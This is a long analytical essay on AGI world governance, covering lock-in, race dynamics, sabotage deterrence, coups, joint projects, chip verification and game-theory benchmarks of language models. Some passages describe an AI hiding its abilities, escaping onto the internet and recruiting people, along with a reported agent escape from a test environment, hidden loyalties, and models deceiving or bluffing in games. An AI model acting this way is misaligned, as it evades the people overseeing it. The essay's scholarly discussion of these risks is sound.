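In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine whether a regime could become permanent. They identify forces that have ended stable orders in the past, such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values, and ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove them. They think AGI could make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue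 those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The first part of the argument is that computers could preserve people's intentions more fully than texts do. Laws and scriptures record only a small part of what their writers meant, so later generations interpret them differently. A computer could store an entire mind, either an AI or a copy of a human brain, and use error-correcting codes to repair damage to the file. When a question was disputed, an institution could run the original mind and ask it. If experience began to change that mind's values, the institution could restore the stored version.

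The institution would then need loyal workers and police to carry out the answers, and AI systems could do both jobs. Such an institution could be very hard to overthrow if it had no outside rivals and no independent people in its forces. Jess Riedel, one of the three, has used Bostrom's term "singleton" to define this result. Under that definition, which *What is lock-in?* explains, an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time.

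The lock-in claim is about what technology would allow, and nobody can test a prediction about millions of years. Holden Karnofsky had made lock-in part of his case that this century could be the most important in history, but he later listed it among the case's weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no detailed technical report supported it. The 2022 report fills in much of the missing detail, but its argument still depends on AI systems staying loyal in situations their designers did not foresee.

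Permanence is also part of a singleton's appeal. A good one would have to keep its goals through thousands of replacements, or the dangers it had removed would return. But the error-correcting codes and stored minds that could preserve those goals would work equally well for a bad one. People would therefore have to be very sure of a singleton's values before making it stable, while they still had little experience of how it behaved.

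### Or would it decay?

Robin Hanson, who modelled the rush to colonise space, has the opposite worry. He argues on his blog that a world government would probably decay. Old organisations and large computer programs tend to become harder to change, because their parts come to depend on each other in ways nobody fully understands. This usually does limited harm, since younger rivals replace them. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep decaying until it caused civilisation to collapse.

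A superintelligence might avoid this by redesigning its institutions from scratch whenever they became too complicated, which human governments cannot do without a revolution. It is unclear whether it could redesign itself as easily without altering its goals. Hanson and Caplan could both be right if a world government oppressed people for centuries and then collapsed. The evidence for either prediction comes from states and companies that had competitors, since no government has ruled the world.

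### Who would have the right to rule?

Bostrom accepts that people might see a world authority as less legitimate than their own government because it would be more distant. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) tries to address this problem. In case the first project to build artificial general intelligence becomes a world government in practice, it recommends that a coalition of democratic countries run the project under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe.

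Each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small countries did not get disproportionate power. If each person had one vote, a country could take over by creating people as fast as possible, whether digital minds or children raised by robots. Fixing the votes prevents this, but Forethought acknowledges that the weights could later become badly mismatched with population.

Forethought prefers a coalition to a government of all countries, partly because it thinks the United States would not give up that much power. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a good argument against autocracy, but it would do little to persuade the billions of people the coalition leaves out.

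The arrangement would be temporary to guard against lock-in, so that people could design a better government later with the help of superintelligent advisers. Forethought compares it to Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which started under interim agreements that its members later renegotiated. But Intelsat could not have disarmed its members, and a coalition with overwhelming power would face a commitment problem when its term ended, because the countries in charge would have more to lose by renegotiating and nobody outside could force them to. Forethought says it holds these recommendations weakly.

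### What Bostrom has conceded and revised

Bostrom's support for a singleton was conditional from the beginning. In the original paper, he wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral" and that trying to create one by force could be costly and risky. He predicted that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, but he did not recommend it. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) barely discusses the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, because Bostrom considered them well known, and reaches no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh them.

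Bostrom's recent work focuses more on the danger of concentrated power. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that companies should develop artificial general intelligence while people and governments around the world buy shares in them, but takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He calculates that a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 means everyone has the same share and 1 means one person has everything. For worldwide share ownership, the figure is roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal.

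Bostrom intends this arrangement mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and finds it very hard to imagine what good government would look like afterwards. He also wrote in a preamble to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that he was not proposing the model out of great conviction.

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom adds a worry he had not emphasised before, that a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion, might put off superintelligence for ever. Its leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then new leaders with the same preference would have replaced them. If there were rival powers, one of them would probably go ahead and break the cycle. Bostrom also warns that the machinery for enforcing a worldwide ban could lead towards global totalitarianism.

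Neither paper withdraws the 2014 claim. But in his 2026 list of the benefits of a well-designed superintelligence, Bostrom describes it as advising people on decisions that affect the whole world and helping to "coordinate efforts to avoid war", both of which it could do without taking control.

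## How one AI could come to control the world, and what the attempt would risk

A superintelligence could come to rule the world without anyone agreeing that it should. It would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence*, he describes how this might happen: AI starts to improve very quickly, the leading project pulls far ahead of the next, and whoever controls it uses the lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Any of these steps could fail, but even the prospect of success is dangerous, because it gives states a reason to race for that lead and to attack whoever seems to be winning.

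### How a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom calls the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes some intermediate length of time, the outcome depends on how far ahead the first project is. Bostrom compares six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted, and finds that the gap between the first country and the second ranged from one month to 60 months. The gap was one month for putting a person in space, 49 months for the atomic bomb, and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

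In Bostrom's account, the speed of improvement is the effort going into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first. At a point he calls the crossover, the AI begins to supply more than all the people working on it, so every improvement also speeds up the next. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover and then grows a thousandfold in a little under 18 months. His equation gives these results for a rival that is always three months behind:

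| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.1 times |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 times |
| 15 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 times |
| 17 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 times |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 8.1 | More than 120 times |

The lead becomes far more valuable even though it never gets longer. Real growth would run into physical limits, and Bostrom meant the curve only as an illustration.

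*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises the opposing view before disagreeing with it. On that view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, one project can hardly out-invent the rest of the world, and followers can trade for new technology, steal it or form coalitions against the leader. The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few countries, but there were always several, and they kept each other in check. Growth in the table is smooth throughout, so it shows how Kokotajlo could still be right without sudden jumps.

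The evidence so far fits either view. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. Raschka's estimate for December 2026 was three months, though he measured only publicly available models. METR's figures on OpenAI's models suggest that progress has sped up since early 2026, and Amodei attributes this mainly to AI helping to build AI. So the leader has sped up without obviously widening its lead. We would expect this in the cases described in the upper rows of the table, but also during a single burst of progress that soon fades.

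A rival could also close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model, which is only a computer file. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely do this now if it wanted to. The leader might prevent this by becoming much better at cyber defence.

### Would being first mean winning?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, whose theory of war explains why states fail to settle their disputes, doubts that any AI could give one state control over another that has nuclear weapons. To conquer a nuclear power safely, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all its weapons in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender could disconnect its control systems from outside networks and choose some of its plans by tossing coins, so that no intelligence could predict them.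 If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He thinks sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible once people may imagine any ability they like for an AI. This is reasonable advice for governments, but his argument doesn't rule out an AI gaining control of a country without defeating its armed forces. Bostrom suggests that an extremely effective propaganda campaign might persuade other nations to lay down their arms.

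Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND has a different reason for doubt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to surpass people in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery would need testing, and someone would have to build factories to make the resulting products. He therefore expects no single moment to give one country complete superiority.

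A state with a decisive lead might also decline to use it. When the United States alone had the atomic bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike to prevent a Soviet one, but the government did neither. Bostrom gives several reasons for restraint. Conquest is expensive and unpredictable, and few states would risk everything they have for a chance of much more. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if sixty people in a group of a hundred can take power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can later exclude the other twenty-five.

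An AI might lack all these inhibitions, and better technology would weaken them in people too. A government that could disarm every rival easily and without killing anyone would be more tempted to do it than one that had to bomb cities.

The AI might also take control from its owners. In Bostrom's scenario, it hides its abilities until it is strong enough to act openly. Meanwhile, it escapes onto the internet, earns or steals money, and persuades people to act for it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in 2026 showed that such an escape is possible, though escaping is a long way from taking over the world.

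### Why the prize makes the race more dangerous

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

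Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this view of the technology and argue that it makes racing a bad idea. If superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, and governments know this, China would see an American project nearing completion as a threat to its survival. It would have to act before the project finished, since afterwards it could do nothing. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

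The United States could avoid this danger if China had not noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race against it. The United States could also try to work in secret, but Katzke and Futerman think China would detect a project this large from its construction sites, electricity use and staff movements. China might hold back if it thought it could still win, but only if the race were so close that neither country had time to spare for safety. Chinese spying would not reduce the danger much either, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

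Winning would bring two further dangers. A project gets a decisive lead only if its AI improves extremely fast, which leaves the least time to learn how to control it. If the project does control its AI, the few people in charge can overpower their own country as well as its enemies, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This result depends heavily on the value given to racing alone. A government confident that it could control a superintelligence, and that nobody would dare attack, might value racing alone at 9. It should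 then hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the value is above 10, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The governments most eager to build a superintelligence would probably assign the higher values.

Fearon would reject the premise, because if nuclear deterrence survives, coming second is bearable and neither racing nor attacking makes sense. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could start a war to prevent a superweapon that was never possible.

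### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could deter states from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that if one state tries, its rivals will disable the project by secretly damaging its training runs or, at the extreme, destroying its data centres. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

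Wildeford and Delaney think the analogy fails, first because the red line is unclear. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war. A defender of the plan replied under their article that the line could be thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help, which would probably last months and be visible from outside. In 2026 this line has come to look blurred, because AI already does part of this research and OpenAI openly aims to automate the rest. A rival would have to pick a point between a useful assistant and full automation, and be willing to fight over it.

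It is also hard to tell how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the plan's creators underestimate this difficulty. Katzke and Futerman point out that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what the AI inside it can do. A state might also spread the work over many small sites or put it underground.

Sabotage could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that under the 2018 American nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this plan requires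 both to be ready to do so. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

Protecting the data centres may not solve the problem. Suppose a state thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as the losses it expects from attacking, and that an attack would halve the chance of domination. Attacking is then worthwhile if the state thinks domination is more than 20 per cent likely. If better protection meant that an attack reduced the chance by only a tenth, attacking would never be worthwhile, but the state could turn to heavier weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI down rather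 than stop it for good.

Supporters of MAIM reply that states could agree to keep their projects vulnerable, for example by concentrating their computers in a few places and not fortifying them. That would also make the AI easier to steal, although supporters count theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that threatening a state bidding for total power is self-defence, and that ideas about what is acceptable change with circumstances. States may think this way once they feel threatened, but a crisis is a bad time to work out their red lines.

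Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI brings, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. These strategies make sense if AI advances gradually, but in a takeoff like the one in the table, a country could keep all its data centres and still fall hopelessly behind within a month.

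### Who would control it

| Route | Who would control the AI | What might stop others from resisting |
|---|---|---|
| One company or state wins | Its leaders, unless the AI escapes their control | They notice too late or are too weak |
| A small group seizes power | A head of state, AI executives or military officers | AI replaces the people whose refusal could stop a coup |
| States build it together | Member governments, by vote | Members get a share of control, and outsiders get benefits for staying out of the race |

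A company about to win the AI race would probably not stay independent. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to takeoff, and to steal or destroy foreign ones if they can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends keeping detailed plans for responding to threats of military action, theft of the project's models and power grabs from inside. Even an elected government that ruled the world would answer to only a small share of its people. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project was ultimately accountable to American voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults.

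### Taking power from the inside

A government that controls a decisive AI could also lose it to a few of its own people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt this, even in established democracies. Every ruler now needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but AI systems could do their jobs and be loyal to one person. Someone could also build such a loyalty into a system during its development, without the knowledge of the army or ministry that later uses it. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

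In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson describes three ways this could happen. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, which is the only one of the three that looks much like a traditional coup. A private group could also build its own robot forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his or her power.

A coup would give the plotters control of only one country. To control the world, they would need that country to have a decisive lead already, which is why the leading project is the one to worry about. Bostrom's conspirators had to fear being excluded by a smaller group, but that fear would offer little protection here, since one person with a loyal AI workforce needs no fellow conspirators.

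Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several groups access to the most capable ones, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. These measures conflict with the secrecy that a race encourages, because each extra group with access could leak secrets to a rival.

### A joint project

Several states could avoid racing each other by building the AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version, in which only one institution may develop advanced AI and its members enforce a worldwide ban on everyone else.

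Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has a more detailed plan, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are important to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four of the other eight founders.

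The plan adds physical safeguards because votes would mean little if one member could seize the AI. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down all the data centres, and each member would hold part of the encrypted model. Taking full control would be difficult as long as the switches worked and nobody had an unencrypted copy. The American government would be in the best position to get round the switches and the encryption, because half the computers would be in the United States and American companies would probably be doing the work.

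Members would have to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but agreed to the same limit would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all trade connected with AI. The project would also train models three to ten times larger than anyone otherwise would, to get far enough ahead that it could pause without being overtaken. Forethought accepts that this would bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but considers the extra control worth it.

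Bostrom thinks his own plan for worldwide share ownership of AI companies would be more practical than a new Intelsat, especially if artificial general intelligence is close.

China could join Forethought's project but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to include it as one. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and acknowledges that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. The Chinese government might see a coalition with an American majority and a deliberately large lead as very similar to the American project in *The Manhattan Trap*.

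China would have to trust promises of shared benefits from countries that would soon be too powerful for anyone to enforce those promises. Bostrom recalls that in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

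## Agreement among many powers with AI's help

States could stay independent and use AI to make better agreements with each other, instead of letting one AI rule them. Agreements fail when states have secrets they can't safely share, when nothing enforces their promises, when inspection is too burdensome, or when too many parties have to agree. AI might help with all four problems, but hardly any of the tools exist yet in a form rival states could use.

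### Proving a claim without giving away the secret

In the earlier example of two states disputing a prize worth 100, B had a 0.7 chance of winning a war but could not prove it without revealing its secret weapon. If B could prove this and still keep the weapon secret, A would expect only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting. Both would then prefer any division that gave A between 20 and 40 to war.

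Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day make this possible. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs already work for statements about data, but nobody knows how to turn a state's chance of winning a war into data that its enemy would accept. A state's determination is even harder to prove. Assadi speculates about using reliable lie detectors or leaving decisions to AI systems whose intentions others could examine.

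Confidential inspection is a more modest idea. In an earlier example, a working arms treaty was worth 2 to each side, but thorough inspection exposed secrets worth 2.5. The two sides could instead have an AI inspect everything and report only whether anyone had broken the treaty. They could then erase the AI, which they cannot do with a human inspector. If this reduced the loss from exposure to 0.5, both would want the treaty.

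The powers would still have to trust the inspector's software. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, set a task based on nuclear disarmament, in which a device measures an object and reports only whether it is a warhead. Contestants had to write code that looked legitimate to expert judges but would accept fake warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A large AI model would be much harder to check than a short program.

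### Promises that hold

States could also deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties in 2012. The deposit would provide the penalty needed to discourage cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody would have to collect it afterwards. Software that holds money until agreed conditions are met already exists, though Assadi notes that its typical users have been criminals. But no deposit would deter a state that expected cheating to give it control of the world.

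Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to take control of them.

Powers could also make commitments that others can read. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose each side submits a program that holds back if the other side's program is identical to it, and arms otherwise. If both submit this program, both hold back and each gets 3. If one side submits a program that arms instead, the other side's program detects the difference and arms too, so the first side gets only 1. A method that works in a single round would be very valuable where a betrayal could leave no later round in which to respond.

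Governments are not programs, but they could let one make a decision for them. The other side would then need proof that the program it had read was the one making the decision. Nobody can yet read a modern AI model's code and reliably tell what it will do.

### Bargaining in large groups

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, which makes 17,766 pairs of governments that might disagree. A treaty that involves just ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible versions. AI negotiators could compare far more versions than diplomats can, and might find one that every government prefers to having no treaty.

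Some evidence suggests that AI can help groups agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator that drafted joint statements for groups of British people with different political views. Participants generally preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, but they gave up nothing by agreeing. Language models have also learned to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a 2022 study found that they negotiated impressively but were worryingly prone to deceive.

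Countries still have a reason to cheat on a treaty, even a good one drafted by skilful AI negotiators. In the earlier example of ten countries cutting pollution, each gains 0.7 by leaving the work to the others.

| Obstacle | What exists | What people have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Zero-knowledge proofs about data | Proofs of military strength or determination |
| Weak commitment | Software that holds deposits | Treaty bots; governments bound by programs that others can read |
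| Costly monitoring | Small test systems for AI chips | AI inspectors with access to secret sites |
| Too many parties | AI mediators tested on volunteers | AI negotiators with authority to bargain for states |

### Language models in a shared fishery

If AI systems are going to bargain for states, it matters how they behave when cooperation is difficult. In GovSim, a simulation published by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, language models play fishers who share a lake. For up to 12 simulated months, they alternate between choosing their catches and talking freely, according to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

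In *Theory of Scene* (2026), five players share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5. The players can therefore take 10 each every month, for a total of 600 over 12 months. If each tries to take 12, they empty the lake in the third month with a total catch of 160.

Few of the original models kept the fishery going. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of fishing. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models kept it going more often. These results are now outdated because models have become much better at planning.

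In a newer version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents propose rules and vote on them, and software carries out the ones they adopt. When fish were plentiful, this raised the whole group's chance of surviving by 22.5 percentage points. Elinor Ostrom similarly found that people often manage a shared resource well when they write their own rules. But the agents' advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five.

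### Language models in high-stakes games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. They used a language model to turn entries in a database of AI risks into stories with the structure of a known game. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played against itself, and the researchers counted how often it reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff:

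| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% | 61% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score but behave very differently. GPT-5.2 did worse in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, though the payoffs would suggest the opposite. More capable models did not consistently do better. When different models played each other, the average fell by 6 points, with most of the loss falling on the most cooperative models.

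The wording also mattered. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate at which models reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the numbers, models defected about 91 per cent of the time.

They then tested five remedies on six models by describing each one in the prompt. A trusted mediator who privately advised both players raised the rate of best joint outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. Assurance can solve a stag hunt, but it can be dangerous in chicken, where models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages.

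The mediator's success may not carry over to states. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player still gains by ignoring advice to cooperate, so the mediator succeeded mostly because the models tend to follow advice. A government would have more reason than the models to ignore it.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was an accident.

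The models bluffed without being told to. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made an opponent yield, and no model backed down or made a concession, though some reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Conflict accelerated when both sides found each other credible, which suggests that believable commitments don't always keep the peace. But every game ended with a winner, which may have made compromise look like failure.

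*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of the time, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely not to escalate at all.

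The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The study also covers arms control, where the models differed from each other much less than in crises.

All these tests measure what a model does when someone describes a situation and asks for a choice. Small changes in wording can change the answer, which is a good reason not to let such a system make important decisions alone. The tests are much weaker evidence of how a negotiator would behave if a government had trained it for the job and supplied it with instructions, secret intelligence and officials to approve its offers. Those instructions could matter more than the model's own tendencies, as they did when language models played the AI race game. None of the tests reproduces the opponents a real negotiator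 would face, who would have spent months trying to manipulate it. Companies have also released more capable models since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Counting chips

AI could also be the subject of an agreement. Training a leading AI model is harder to hide than an anthrax culture in an ordinary laboratory, because it takes large numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore calls computing power one of the most promising things to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit how many calculations anyone may use to train a model, and check compliance by tracking chips and monitoring their use.

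*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, because secret data centres would be hard to find. Inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres immediately if governments let them in. Later, they might be able to verify chips' locations remotely.

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is doing. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check this without exposing company secrets:

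1. Devices attached to a data centre's network cables capture the traffic between its machines.
2. The other country receives only a short code calculated from each record, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The owner keeps the record.
3. The other country later picks some records at random, and the owner has to load them into a secure computer with no outside connection.
4. That computer repeats the work and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the chips were training a model or just running one.

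Random checks can be very effective. If one record in 1,000 came from forbidden work, checking 5,000 records at random would have a 99.3 per cent chance of catching at least one. False alarms are a harder problem. If inspectors made a million checks a day, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing because of a hardware fault, they would get one false alarm a day on average. Cankaya warns that a cheat could blame real violations on malfunctions, but that treating every malfunction as cheating would quickly destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate failed checks.

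Only parts of such a system exist. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that builds similar software, Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering work that its approach needs and found only four active.

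### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal is *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040.

The two governments first declare their computing power and pause the training of new models. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the team expects the governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips then go to data centres that both countries can audit with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to get ready.

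After long negotiations, training resumes under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies must reveal their algorithms and give others access to their models. In the mid-2030s, AI progress stops at about the level of the most brilliant people, and large numbers of these AIs work on making more advanced systems safe.

To discourage either country from breaking the agreement, each builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. In *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other have them. This is a clever answer to the commitment problem, but if the chips survived, the collapse would leave both countries with far more computing power for a new race than they had at the start.

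Around 2040 in Plan A, if everyone is very certain that the AIs are safe, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. The result would be close to a singleton, but one that governments had chosen and had years to test.

### Why China would agree

Plan A suggests that China might accept an enforced tie because it is behind, so a tie would improve its position. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) likewise argues that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently. It proposes that the United States use the threat of "throttling", which means restricting trade in ways that hold back Chinese AI, to get both countries to slow down.

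Such a threat works only if China believes that agreeing would spare it the restrictions. If it expects American chip controls to continue anyway, it gains little by signing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes how Washington could either use its controls to bargain or enforce them strictly, and predicts something in between. The controls might then be too weak to put much pressure on China, and Washington might still be unwilling to lift them in return for an agreement.

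Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, proposes keeping safety talks separate from economic competition. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that the talks could become another way to contain the country. Thorbecke wants each side to learn what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse to race. This would be easier to achieve than Goldstein and Salib's deal, but it would not place limits on either side.

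Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact does not need trust. The two governments disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of AI. Wagman proposes that they agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or trying to manipulate tests, and on which work to slow or stop when those signs appear. They would have to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each would be better off keeping the agreement. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also says that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust.

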